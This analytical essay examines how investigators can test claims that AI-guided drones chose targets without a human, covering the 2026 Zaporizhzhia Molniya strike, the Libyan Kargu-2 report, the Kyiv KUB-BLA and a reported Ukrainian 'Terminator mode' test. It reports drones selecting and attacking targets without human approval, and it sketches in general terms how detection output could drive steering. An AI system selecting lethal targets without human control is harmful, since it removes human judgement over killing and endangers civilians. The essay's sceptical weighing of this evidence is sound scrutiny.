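A drone's parts and flight path do not show what its software would do without a human. The files on its computer are more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely get to see them. An unusually detailed public account describes the files from a drone used to attack Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The small Russian drone exploded near a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Ukrainian officials say they read the software and that the drone was choosing its own targets.

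### The attack

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) gives its declared range as up to 40 kilometres and notes that the standard version needs an operator and a radio link.

Russian forces attacked more than one gas station in the city that morning, according to УНН's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі, є постраждалі* (2026). That evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) cited the head of the regional administration as saying that a drone had hit the grounds of a station and damaged cars there. By then, the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured.

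The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later, on 24 August. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and that, once it was close, its software chose the exact object to hit, "most likely propane tanks". Kramer's sources were drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

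The drone crashed before reaching any tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Officials first said the drone hit the station's grounds, and later said it hit a wall. Early reports often get such details wrong, and the wall may be at the edge of the grounds. But more than one station was under attack that morning, so someone may also have confused two strikes.

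Because the drone crashed, nobody saw what it would have attacked. That its target was the propane tanks is an inference, and it may have hit the wall while it was still navigating, before its software had picked out any object. None of these accounts suggests that the drone selected the three people who died. Verification has to establish whether Russia sent a weapon that could select its own target, and whether the weapon was working in that mode on 6 July.

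### Five pieces of evidence

Kramer reports that air-defence commanders first suspected autonomous control because the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas. The day after the strike, Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who inspected the V2U wrecks and now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said that these Molniyas had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

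This is persuasive for drones that came down whole but weaker for one that exploded, because an antenna can be a few centimetres of wire. A drone controlled through an optical fibre would also need no antenna, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But the spool of fibre should be obvious in an intact aircraft, and the AI version reportedly carried only a camera and a computer.

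**Radio silence.** Ukrainian air-defence officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted. Ukrainian troops are used to picking up transmissions from Molniyas, so the silence is informative. Kabachynskyi describes soldiers intercepting the video feed from two ordinary Molniyas, locating them and passing the position to a unit that could destroy them. The local units were therefore probably listening on the right frequencies, although the officials have not said which receivers were running that morning. Drones flying preset routes would also have been silent, so silence alone does not show that these were autonomous.

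Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, also mentions that the drones came in waves. This adds very little to the evidence, because Russia launches an ordinary Molniya somewhere along the front every minute, according to Kabachynskyi's source, who runs a command centre in southern Ukraine.

**A Jetson Orin.** Officials showed New York Times reporters the debris of two unexploded drones. The reporters photographed the computer module inside them and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin. This is the only one of the five items that anyone outside Ukraine is known to have checked, and it came from other drones. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is much weaker evidence of what happened on 6 July,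 because Russia also puts Nvidia computers in drones that attack only on an operator's command.

Officials said the module stored images of the terrain that let the drone navigate by landmarks. These would explain how it could reach a gas station without satellite navigation. They don't show whether the drone itself chose what to hit once it arrived, because a drone also needs to find its way when a person has chosen the exact point of impact.

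An outside investigator could still use the methods for geolocating video to work out what ground the pictures cover and whether the route ends at the gas station near where the three people died.

**Code listing target types.** Officials said they had examined code showing what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Of the five items, only this one points directly to target selection. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description fits the officials' account, but Kramer does not say whether Kushnikov read the files.

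Beskrestnov's warning about autonomous Molniyas three days before the strike supports the Ukrainian account. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) quotes his Facebook post of 3 July, which said that Russia had begun using them on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave protection. Nobody, then, invented the story after the strike to explain the deaths. However, examiners who had read the post already expected to find an autonomous drone.

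### Which drone did the files come from?

The published accounts differ in how they describe the module the officials read. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Meduza refers to the computer in the drone that struck the city, and points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article.

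About six drones flew together, so a module described as "from the attack" could have come from any of them, and the one that killed three people had exploded. If all the drones took off with the same software, a module from another drone would be almost as useful, provided that someone could show it belonged to the group. A module from a drone that crashed on another day could show what some AI Molniyas can do, but not what the drone that killed the three people did.

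Investigators address that gap with a chain of custody, the record of who has held each item. For the fatal drone, it would begin with photographs of the debris before anyone moved it and close-ups of any serial number on the module. A technician would then copy the storage through a device that blocks writing, since even switching on the computer can alter files. The technician would also calculate a hash value, which an examiner in another country could later compare with the hash of a second copy.

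A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the files since the technician made the first copy, but not that the files were on the drone when it fell. Anyone with a Jetson can load software onto it, copy the storage and publish a valid hash. For the hours or days between the crash and the copying, outsiders have to trust the handlers' record or find details that would be hard to fake, such as a flight log that ends at the same second as the explosion in a shop's security video. That match would be stronger evidence if the officials had not seen the video when they released the log.

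Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a custody record, a published copy of the files, an examination by an outside laboratory or a Russian reply. Russia loses little by ignoring a report about one cheap drone, so its silence is not an admission. Ukraine has a legitimate reason to withhold the files. Beskrestnov said the military was quietly working out how to counter the new drones, and publishing the files could show Russia which weaknesses Ukraine had found.

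Despite the secrecy, the claim has become more definite as others repeated it. Kramer wrote that the attack "would be" the first documented case of its kind. The OECD entry *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls it one of the first "confirmed" cases. The entry is labelled "AI generated" and does not represent the organisation's official views. It also states that the drone independently selected and struck a gas station, but by Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone struck a wall. Tom's Hardware, Meduza and The Insider all draw on the same New York Times investigation, so the four articles count as a single source on the central question.

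### What the code could establish

Beskrestnov told NV that such drones usually run YOLOv5, a free image-recognition program that anyone can download. According to an analysis by Bondar, relayed in the personal blog post *Blitzkrieg* (elmerdata, 2026), the V2U also runs YOLOv5.

YOLOv5 contains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. The program takes one frame of video and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network does nothing else, so separate code determines what happens next.

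Suppose that the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and that the network reports a propane tank with a confidence of 0.86, centred 80 pixels to the right of the middle. The direction of the tank is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{80}{320/\tan 30^\circ}\right) \approx 8^\circ$$

to the right. If the code passes that angle to the autopilot, the drone turns towards the tank, takes another frame and corrects its course again. If the code only draws a square on a screen, the same detection is an aid for a human pilot.

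An examiner would start with the list of classes. The standard version of YOLOv5 recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, including people and trucks, so finding "person" or "truck" in a drone's software may mean only that the developer kept the standard list. That list does not include propane tanks, so if Ukrainian officials did find a propane tank class, somebody had collected or generated pictures of propane tanks and trained the network on them.

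That would be good evidence of purpose, but it would not show how the weapon was controlled. A system can use a class for navigation. Kramer's examples of what such systems learn to recognise include "river", which is more useful as a landmark than as a target. Lock-on guidance software can also use a list of target classes, because a pilot can more easily mark a tank that the computer has already outlined.

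The examiner therefore has to follow the program from the detection to the steering commands and look for any point where it waits for approval. If a detection leads straight to a dive, the weapon can select and attack a target without a human. If the program waits for a message from an operator, a human is in the loop, at least in that mode.

Here the hardware helps explain the software. A drone without a receiver cannot get approval, so an approval step in its code would probably be one that the developers had switched off but left in from an earlier, piloted version.

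Running the software would be a better test than reading it. An examiner could connect a copy to a flight simulator, simulate the approach to the gas station and record the steering commands. Repeating the run with the tanks removed, or moved to a neighbouring yard, would show whether the program was steering toward the tanks or toward a fixed position. The officials told Kramer that they had examined the code, which is different from running this kind of test.

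### What could stay hidden

Examiners often have no files to read, because designers can encrypt or destroy the storage. Beskrestnov said that an AI Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia within days of the strike had a separate detonation circuit meant to set off an explosion when someone opened the top cover. The unencrypted files are no reason to suspect a forgery, even though the designers added a booby trap. Developers have to set up encryption on a Jetson themselves, and a team in a hurry might well have relied on the explosive.

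Even readable files may not show whether the drone was searching for its own target. The same program can have one mode that searches for targets and another that flies to a stored point, with the mode set by a single entry in a settings file. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had also aimed these drones at military recruitment centres. A recruitment centre is usually an ordinary building, and software that recognises general classes of object would have difficulty distinguishing it from the offices next door, so the crew more likely gave the drone a position or a stored picture of the particular building. If so, AI Molniyas have a mode in which a human picks the exact target, and the presence of the search code does not show that it was active on 6 July.

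The setting may survive in the storage, or it may have existed only in working memory, which is lost when the power fails. The unit that launched the drone would know which mode it chose. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's early view is that the 50th Varyag, a Russian drone brigade, is the main user of the AI version, but the brigade's records are not available.

The software on a recovered drone may also differ from what the drone in the fatal strike ran, because developers often change a weapon's software while testing it. Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas in the city since May, according to Ukraine, and Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before the strike. A New York Times photograph taken on 24 July, 18 days after the strike, shows an investigator with a recovered Molniya. A drone from June may lack a function that had been added by the day of the strike,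 and one from late July may have a function that was added afterwards.

An examiner can have all of the network's weights and still not know when the drone will attack. Even the small version of YOLOv5 has about seven million weights, and none of them contains a rule such as "dive at a propane tank". Whether the drone attacks depends on a threshold in another part of the software. Suppose the network gives a propane tank a score of 0.86 and a round water tank 0.55. With the same weights, the drone may attack either tank if the threshold is 0.5, but only the propane tank if it is 0.7.

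Inspecting the weights also cannot reveal which other objects the network would mistake for a tank. Examiners have to test it on thousands of pictures, and they may never think to include the one that causes the error.

### If an operator chose the gas station, did software choose the target?

If what the officials told Kramer is true, a Russian crew decided to attack a gas station, a civilian site, and entered the route. The drone's software was then supposed to find a target there. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike", but by Kramer's account people had made that decision before the drone took off, and the software only had to select which part of the gas station to hit.

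Under the ICRC's definition, the weapon would still be autonomous. The crew supplied a place and a general description of a target, and a match between the description and the camera picture would trigger the attack. The Harpy works the same way with radars. According to the blog post *Blitzkrieg*, a person now picks the mission area and the machine picks the object.

The Pentagon's definition gives a less certain result, because a lawyer could argue that the pumps and tanks of one gas station are a "specific target group" that the operator selected. An opponent could reply that the phrase covers only things the operator has identified, and that a crew 30 kilometres away may not have known how many tanks there were or whether a fuel lorry was parked beside them.

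How much the software decided depends on what else it could have attacked. If the station had a single tank, which the crew had seen in a satellite picture, and the drone could not search beyond the forecourt, the software did little more than lock-on guidance, with a written description in place of a marker. If it could have attacked a similar tank behind a block of flats 200 metres away, it made a real and dangerous choice. The size of the search area and the distance at which the search begins, both numbers in the software, would largely settle this, but the published accounts give neither.

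The same numbers would help in judging responsibility for the deaths. The crew endangered people by sending an explosive drone towards a gas station beside an apartment building, whichever object the software selected. The drone apparently crashed because it failed to avoid an obstacle. A drone with the same navigation software could have hit the same wall even if a human had chosen the point of impact.

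### Combining the signs

Each sign in this case has a different innocent explanation. A preset route explains only the silence, and lock-on guidance explains only the list of target classes. A small calculation shows how much an investigator can conclude from the signs together, and where that conclusion is fragile.

This example compares four explanations for the attack: software chose the target, a human chose it and the software locked on, the drone flew to a preset point, or a hidden pilot flew it all the way. All the inputs below are illustrative assumptions. The starting probability that software chose the target is fairly low because Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision at scale only for lock-on guidance. The next two columns give the chance of each finding if the explanation is true.

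| Explanation | Starting chance | Radio silence | Code finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software chose the target | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% |
| Human chose, software locked on | 50% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Preset point | 30% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Hidden pilot | 10% | 0.05 | 0.1 | under 1% |

To get the result, multiply the three figures in each row and divide by the sum of all four products. For the first row this gives

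$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.072 + 0.015 + 0.0135 + 0.0005} = \frac{0.072}{0.101} \approx 0.71$$

The radio silence alone would raise the probability of the first explanation from 10 to 23 percent. It would raise that of the preset point from 30 to 69 percent, because a drone following a stored route is expected to be silent. The code finding then makes the first explanation more probable than the preset point.

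The 0.05 probability of that finding if the drone was sent to a preset point is probably the least secure number in the table. It is based on the assumption that a crew attacking a fixed point would use a drone without target-recognition software. But if Russia loads the same package onto every AI Molniya and lets the crew pick a mode, as the attacks on recruitment centres suggest, the drone would carry that software even when attacking a fixed point. Changing 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the final probability of the first explanation from 71 percent to 43 percent.

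So far the calculation takes the officials' report about the code as true. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that they would report such a finding even if it were untrue, through a mix-up between wrecks, an overconfident reading of the code or deliberate invention. A likelihood of $p$ then becomes

$$p' = p + 0.2\,(1 - p)$$

The figure rises only from 0.8 to 0.84 for self-targeting software, but from 0.05 to 0.24 for a preset point. The chance that software chose the target falls to 48 percent, and the chance of a preset point recovers to 41 percent.

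The drop is large because only the code finding in the table separates those two explanations. Even radio evidence proving that no operator had any link to the drone would raise the estimate only from 48 to 54 percent. A custody record good enough to cut the chance of a false report from 20 to 5 percent would raise it to 63 percent.

The calculation also treats the two findings as independent, although the radio silence and the code both reached the public through Ukrainian officials. If there is a 20 percent chance that those officials would report both findings regardless of what happened, the estimate falls to 28 percent, and lock-on guidance becomes the most likely explanation at 40 percent. That assumption is harsh because the officials included air-defence crews and forensic examiners, who would have had to make errors that supported the same conclusion or agree on a story. The assumption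 would be much harder to defend if an outside laboratory had its own copy of the files.

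## Accounts by manufacturers, officials and insiders

Nearly everything the public knows about the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones comes from Ukrainian officials. In most other cases nobody has recovered any code, and investigators have only an account, such as a sentence in an official report, a sales brochure, a company's denial or an interview. An account can be better evidence than a photograph, because the person who set a drone's mode knows which mode it was in, but public accounts rarely come from that person.

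### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey supported the government with warships, drones and advisers, in breach of a UN arms embargo. The government began an offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital by early June.

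The best-known statement about an autonomous weapon in combat is in paragraph 63 of the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel, six specialists who monitored the embargo for the UN Security Council, wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

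The panel documented Turkey's transfer of the drone much better than the drone's programming. Its table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2, with 27 May 2020 as the date of identification and Turkey as the responsible party, and refers readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic. The panel says such infographics give the "details and evidence" of the major violations, so annex 30 is part of its case that Turkey supplied the weapon.

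The sentence about programming has no footnote. A general note to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting from the UN mission, the panel's own analysis, two think-tank publications and social media commentary, but does not specify which of these, if any, support the sentence. The panel does credit a confidential source for its statement about Turkish jamming equipment at the end of the same paragraph.

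Elsewhere the panel was cautious. After explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020, it declined to identify the munitions because its pictures weren't sharp enough. It also wrote that one type of Turkish drone had "probably" helped with surveillance. The sentence about the weapon's programming has no qualifier. Somebody with direct knowledge may have briefed the panel, or the drafter may have been describing what the weapon was designed to do.

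Even if the sentence is true, it describes how the weapons were set up, not what happened in any attack. A drone that does not require a data link may still have one, and lock-on guidance also works without a link once a human has picked the target. The word "find" does suggest that the weapon searches for targets on its own. But the panel gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, so investigators have no event to geolocate.

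The panel's table also lists a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars, among the weapons for the government's side. The panel identified it on 6 April 2020 but did not name a supplier. A Harpy searches for its target without a data link. The panel may have counted it among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems", in which case part of the sentence would be true even if a pilot had flown every Kargu-2 in Libya.

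### From the brochure to the headlines

STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's autonomy before the panel wrote about it. In an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, the company says the drone has "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that let it respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. "Respond" could mean choosing a target or only following one. STM's advertising is decent evidence that the drone carries recognition software, but weaker evidence that the software can start an attack.

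Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report on the panel's paragraph, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Within days, other outlets suggested that a robot had hunted people on its own for the first time. One headline read, "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here."

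Most of these articles kept a "may" somewhere but changed details in ways that made the story more definite. UNIDIR wrote that the drones had struck "a column" of retreating troops, although the panel had described convoys and retreating forces in general, over an unspecified period. The Verge, in an otherwise sceptical article, reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones and autonomous weapons. In the panel's text, those words directly follow a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and appear to refer to those systems.

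Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, the lecturer at King's College London, was more doubtful. He thought it reasonable to say that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was." He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

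Kallenborn and McDonald disagree mainly about how much to read into one sentence. Kallenborn is right that "programmed to attack" implies more than a capability, because somebody has to do the programming. But his reading assumes that the panel knew what the crews did, and the panel never explained how it could have known. McDonald's position doesn't require this assumption and seems safer.

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". UNIDIR similarly says that witnesses on the ground could hardly have told whether the drones had a link to an operator. It guessed that the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or weigh legal principles.

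In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, then a law professor at Exeter, notes that the panel did not say for certain that unsupervised weapons had killed anyone. But he describes the Kargu-2 as designed to select and attack people, and supports this with the same phrase about embedded algorithms that STM used. His article and STM's brochure are therefore not independent sources on the drone's capability.

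The manufacturer, STM, then denied the story. According to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, STM denied that the drone can attack autonomously, but the article's opening line says it denied that the drone did so in Libya. STM is in a good position to know what the drone can do, but not what it did in Libya, unless its staff were with the crews. A flat denial of the capability would be hard to reconcile with STM's advertising.

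STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when that helped sales, and to play it down once the UN connected the drone with an illegal arms transfer. The panel lists Turkey among the states that ignored its enquiries about arms supplies or answered without detail. UNIDIR considers a contractor's boasts about AI often about as credible as a bad actor's assurances that a human stays in the loop. That seems fair here, since STM's brochure and its denial came from the same company as its interests changed, and neither is much evidence of what happened outside Tripoli.

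### The KUB-BLA in Kyiv

A similar argument followed in March 2022, when photographs posted online showed a damaged Russian KUB-BLA, apparently in Kyiv. The KUB-BLA is a small loitering munition made by Zala, a subsidiary of the arms company Kalashnikov. Zala had advertised software that recognises objects by class and type in real time, and some commentators asked whether Russia had brought an AI weapon to Ukraine.

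Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at CSIS, assessed the evidence that May and concluded that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, though this could change. The maker's description of the KUB-BLA supports that conclusion. The maker said that a user either enters the target's coordinates by hand or loads an image of the target into the guidance system, and in both cases a person chooses the target before launch.

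Unlike the UN panel's readers, people discussing the KUB-BLA had photographs of a wreck. The photographs showed only the outside of the drone, so they confirmed the model, but the argument about its software still relied on advertising. Ukrainian investigators later found Nvidia computers in other Zala drones. This supports Allen's warning that things could change, but it does not show what was inside the drone in Kyiv.

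### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

A more specific claim appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026). It came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

Kokhanovskyy described a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to a section of the front and switched to what the interview called Terminator mode, in which software looked for targets and attacked them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Human pilots later flew other drones over the area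 and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons by any common definition, because the crew chose an area and the software chose what to hit inside it. The usual alternative explanations are that the drones locked on to targets a person had selected, or that a hidden pilot was flying them. If either were true, Kokhanovskyy would be wrong about how the drones worked, not merely imprecise. The account is clearer than the UN panel's on this point, and it has a named source.

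Kokhanovskyy, the source for the test, said that a Ukrainian military unit ran it and that he was not there, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. The public therefore has a magazine's report of what a manufacturer said an unnamed unit had found. Nobody has published the footage from the piloted drones.

### What killed the soldiers?

The drones sent back no video, so the claim that they killed the soldiers is inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards. The published accounts do not rule out artillery, mortars, mines, gunfire or an attack by an ordinary piloted drone. They also don't say whether anyone had checked the area beforehand, so the soldiers could already have been dead, and the truck wrecked, before the ten quadcopters took off.

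How much this matters depends on how many bodies an observer would expect to find there anyway. Suppose that other weapons leave an average of $m$ newly dead soldiers in such an area over the relevant period, and that the deaths are independent. The chance of finding at least two is then

$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1 - e^{-m}(1 + m)$$

If $m$ is 1, the chance is about 26 percent, and the two bodies provide very little evidence about the drones. If $m$ is 0.1, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and the drones become the obvious explanation. Both values are invented, but the first is not absurd for one of the most contested stretches of the front. Soldiers also tend to die in groups, so two bodies together are less surprising than the formula implies.

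A flight over the area just before the test would have removed most of this doubt. Afterwards, the pilots could have looked for fresh craters and quadcopter parts beside the bodies, or used a thermal camera to see whether the truck was still hot. They may have done all of this, but Kokhanovskyy does not mention it in the published remarks.

There were ten drones and at most three targets, so if each target was hit by only one drone, at least seven drones hit nothing that the pilots noticed. Those drones may have crashed, missed or found nothing to attack. Or several drones may have hit the same truck. The result would be easier to interpret if the unit had recorded where each drone came down.

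Even if the drones killed the soldiers, the software may not have selected them as targets. A drone that recognised the truck and dived on it could have killed two people standing nearby.

The date of the test is also uncertain. Gerald Mako puts it in about mid-2024 in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But Glavnoe.in.ua places it during "counteroffensive operations", which better fits the summer of 2023, when Ukraine was attacking around Bakhmut. By mid-2024, Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack or misremembered the year. An investigator would have to settle the date first, because satellite archives are of little use without one.

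According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying coverage from Ars Technica, a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his drone pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, and that the military takes great care to avoid civilian casualties. His statement does not rule out a single test by a different unit two years earlier, because he was describing his own pilots.

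Kokhanovskyy's interests are mixed. Small Wars Journal reports that he believes Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. Ukrainian officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with companies, so a story about a successful test came at a useful time for him. But he also implied that a military customer may have ignored national policy, and he volunteered that, after the test, "we never implemented it more widely."

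A test of this kind quite plausibly took place. Free recognition software was already available, the distances were short, and a drone maker would probably have heard about it. The claim that the drones killed two soldiers is much less well supported, because it rests on an inspection that outsiders know about only from a man who wasn't there.

### The surveys of 2025 and what changed in 2026

Two surveys published before Kokhanovskyy's interview were more cautious. The Institute for the Study of War had found no large-scale use of AI drones by June 2025. CSIS, in its study of Ukrainian capabilities that year, treated full autonomy as something Ukraine was working towards, with people still making the important decisions.

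A secret test with ten drones would not contradict either survey. The Institute was writing about large-scale use, and both organisations relied heavily on what soldiers, officials and companies were willing to disclose. Researchers would have had little chance of finding a test that a unit kept quiet for two years. The surveys are good evidence that autonomous attacks were not routine in early 2025, but only weak evidence that none had happened.

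They are also out of date. If Beskrestnov is right that Russia was using autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia on a large scale by July 2026, the Institute's judgement held for little more than a year.

### How repetition hardens a claim

Later reports presented the Chasiv Yar story with more certainty, although no second witness came forward. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* called the incident "the first confirmed death" caused by a fully autonomous robot weapon, based on the New Scientist interview. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as the "first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat". This entry, like the database's entry on Zaporizhzhia, is AI-generated.

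Mako notes that the claim originates with Kokhanovskyy and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Nobody else had confirmed it either when later writers cited his original statement as confirmation.

Some versions also attributed the announcement to a more authoritative source than the one that made it. QOSHE's *Ukraine's Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026), a repost of an article from The National Interest, attributes the announcement to a drone developer in its text but to "Ukraine" in its photo caption. A reader who sees only the caption would conclude that a government had admitted to the killings.

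Small details also changed. The "couple of soldiers" became two in Small Wars Journal and "several" in the English text of the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, which was otherwise careful and kept the word "allegedly". Dev.ua reported that the drones took about ten minutes to fly to the front, whereas Futurism reported that they loitered there for roughly ten minutes. Only dev.ua's version allows the speed to be calculated. Covering 3 to 5 kilometres in ten minutes would require flying at 18 to 30 km/h, which is slow for a quadcopter but possible. This adds little to Kokhanovskyy's credibility, since any drone maker could supply a realistic figure.

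Headlines made the Zaporizhzhia finding sound more certain in the same way. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from the Norwegian technology site Tu.no, ends with "mener Ukraina" ("Ukraine believes"). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) states the finding as fact. Both articles appeared on 25 August and drew on the same investigation, so the difference reflects editing rather than evidence.

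Independent accounts are much stronger evidence than articles that repeat a single source. If one account triples the odds that a claim is true, eight independent accounts of the same quality would multiply the odds by $3^8$, or 6,561, while eight articles that all depend on one interview would only triple them.

Circular reporting is usually easy to detect with some patience, by tracing each quotation to the first person who said it and looking for distinctive phrases that several articles share. In this case, "Terminator" and "a couple of soldiers, one truck" lead back to New Scientist. Detection is harder once a database records the story as an entry with a date, a country and a category, because someone who counts the entries may never read the interview. Mako warns that even disputed claims can influence military doctrine, purchases and diplomacy long before anyone has settled the facts.

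### Testing a witness

Investigators first need to establish which parts of an attack a witness knows about first-hand. A programmer knows what the software could do, and the crew who launched the drone know which mode they selected. Someone under attack can say where the drone hit and whether it circled first, but not who or what chose the target. Kokhanovskyy could speak with some authority about how such a mode works, but could only pass on what the unit reported about the bodies.

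A witness's motive matters most when the witness has little access or gives few details. Kokhanovskyy was describing a capability he hopes to develop and sell, so his account needs more corroboration than that of Anisimov, who criticised his own ministry's Uran-9 robot.

That support has to come from details that outsiders can check and that a witness could not easily guess. The truck is the most promising such detail at Chasiv Yar. A 7-metre truck is about 23 pixels long in the sharpest commercial satellite images. With an exact date and location, an analyst could look for images of it intact before the test and burnt afterwards. These would rule out an old wreck, but would not prove that an autonomous drone hit the truck. The launch records of the ten drones would help more, if the unit kept them and agreed to release them.

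Additional witnesses strengthen an account only if they learned of the event independently. Two officers who heard about the test at the same briefing count as one source. A member of the launch crew and a pilot who later flew over the area would count as two, especially if an interviewer questioned them separately and asked each about details the other had not made public.

A case from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya shows that insider testimony can work well when investigators can check it. In January 2020 the cargo ship *Bana* left the Turkish port of Mersin, supposedly for Tunisia. Three crew members later told the Italian authorities that the ship had carried tanks and rocket launchers to Tripoli, escorted by two Turkish frigates. They also said the crew had repeatedly switched off the ship's tracking signal to hide the voyage. By then Italy had seized the ship and arrested its captain,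 so the crew had a motive to blame others.

But the panel had evidence besides their account. The ship's tracking data has a gap of more than 62 hours, a fuel receipt places it in the port of Tripoli on 29 January, and photographs taken on board show howitzers on the deck and a frigate alongside. The panel cited no witness, date or document that would let a reader check its sentence about the Kargu-2's programming in the same way.

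## Official assurances that a human decides

Governments also make claims about their own forces, and the most common is that a human always decides. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official gives a typical version, saying the military ensures that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official does not say which decisions are critical. If choosing a target is one of them, the claim covers every attack. It could then be refuted by one verified attack in which no human chose the target, but not proved by examples of human control, however many there were.

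Even a good sample of attacks leaves room for exceptions. Suppose auditors pick $n$ attacks at random and find that a human approved every one. If software chose the target in a fraction $p$ of all attacks, the chance that the auditors would miss them all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean cases, the true share could therefore still be about 1 percent. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes an American official as saying that Ukraine is making roughly 500,000 small attack drones a month in 2026. If each flew one attack, 1 percent would be 5,000 attacks a month. Outsiders also do not get a random sample, because armies choose which footage to post.

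The claim is easier to refute in principle than in practice, because a counterexample requires proof that software selected the target in a particular attack, which is the hardest thing to establish from open sources. The counterexample must also contradict what the government actually said. "No machine has chosen a target" describes events, "our rules forbid it" describes a policy, and "we are not building such weapons" describes a programme. If the Chasiv Yar test took place as Kokhanovskyy described it, it refutes the first statement for Ukraine but not necessarily the second, because a unit may have broken a rule that really existed.

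### What the American directive requires

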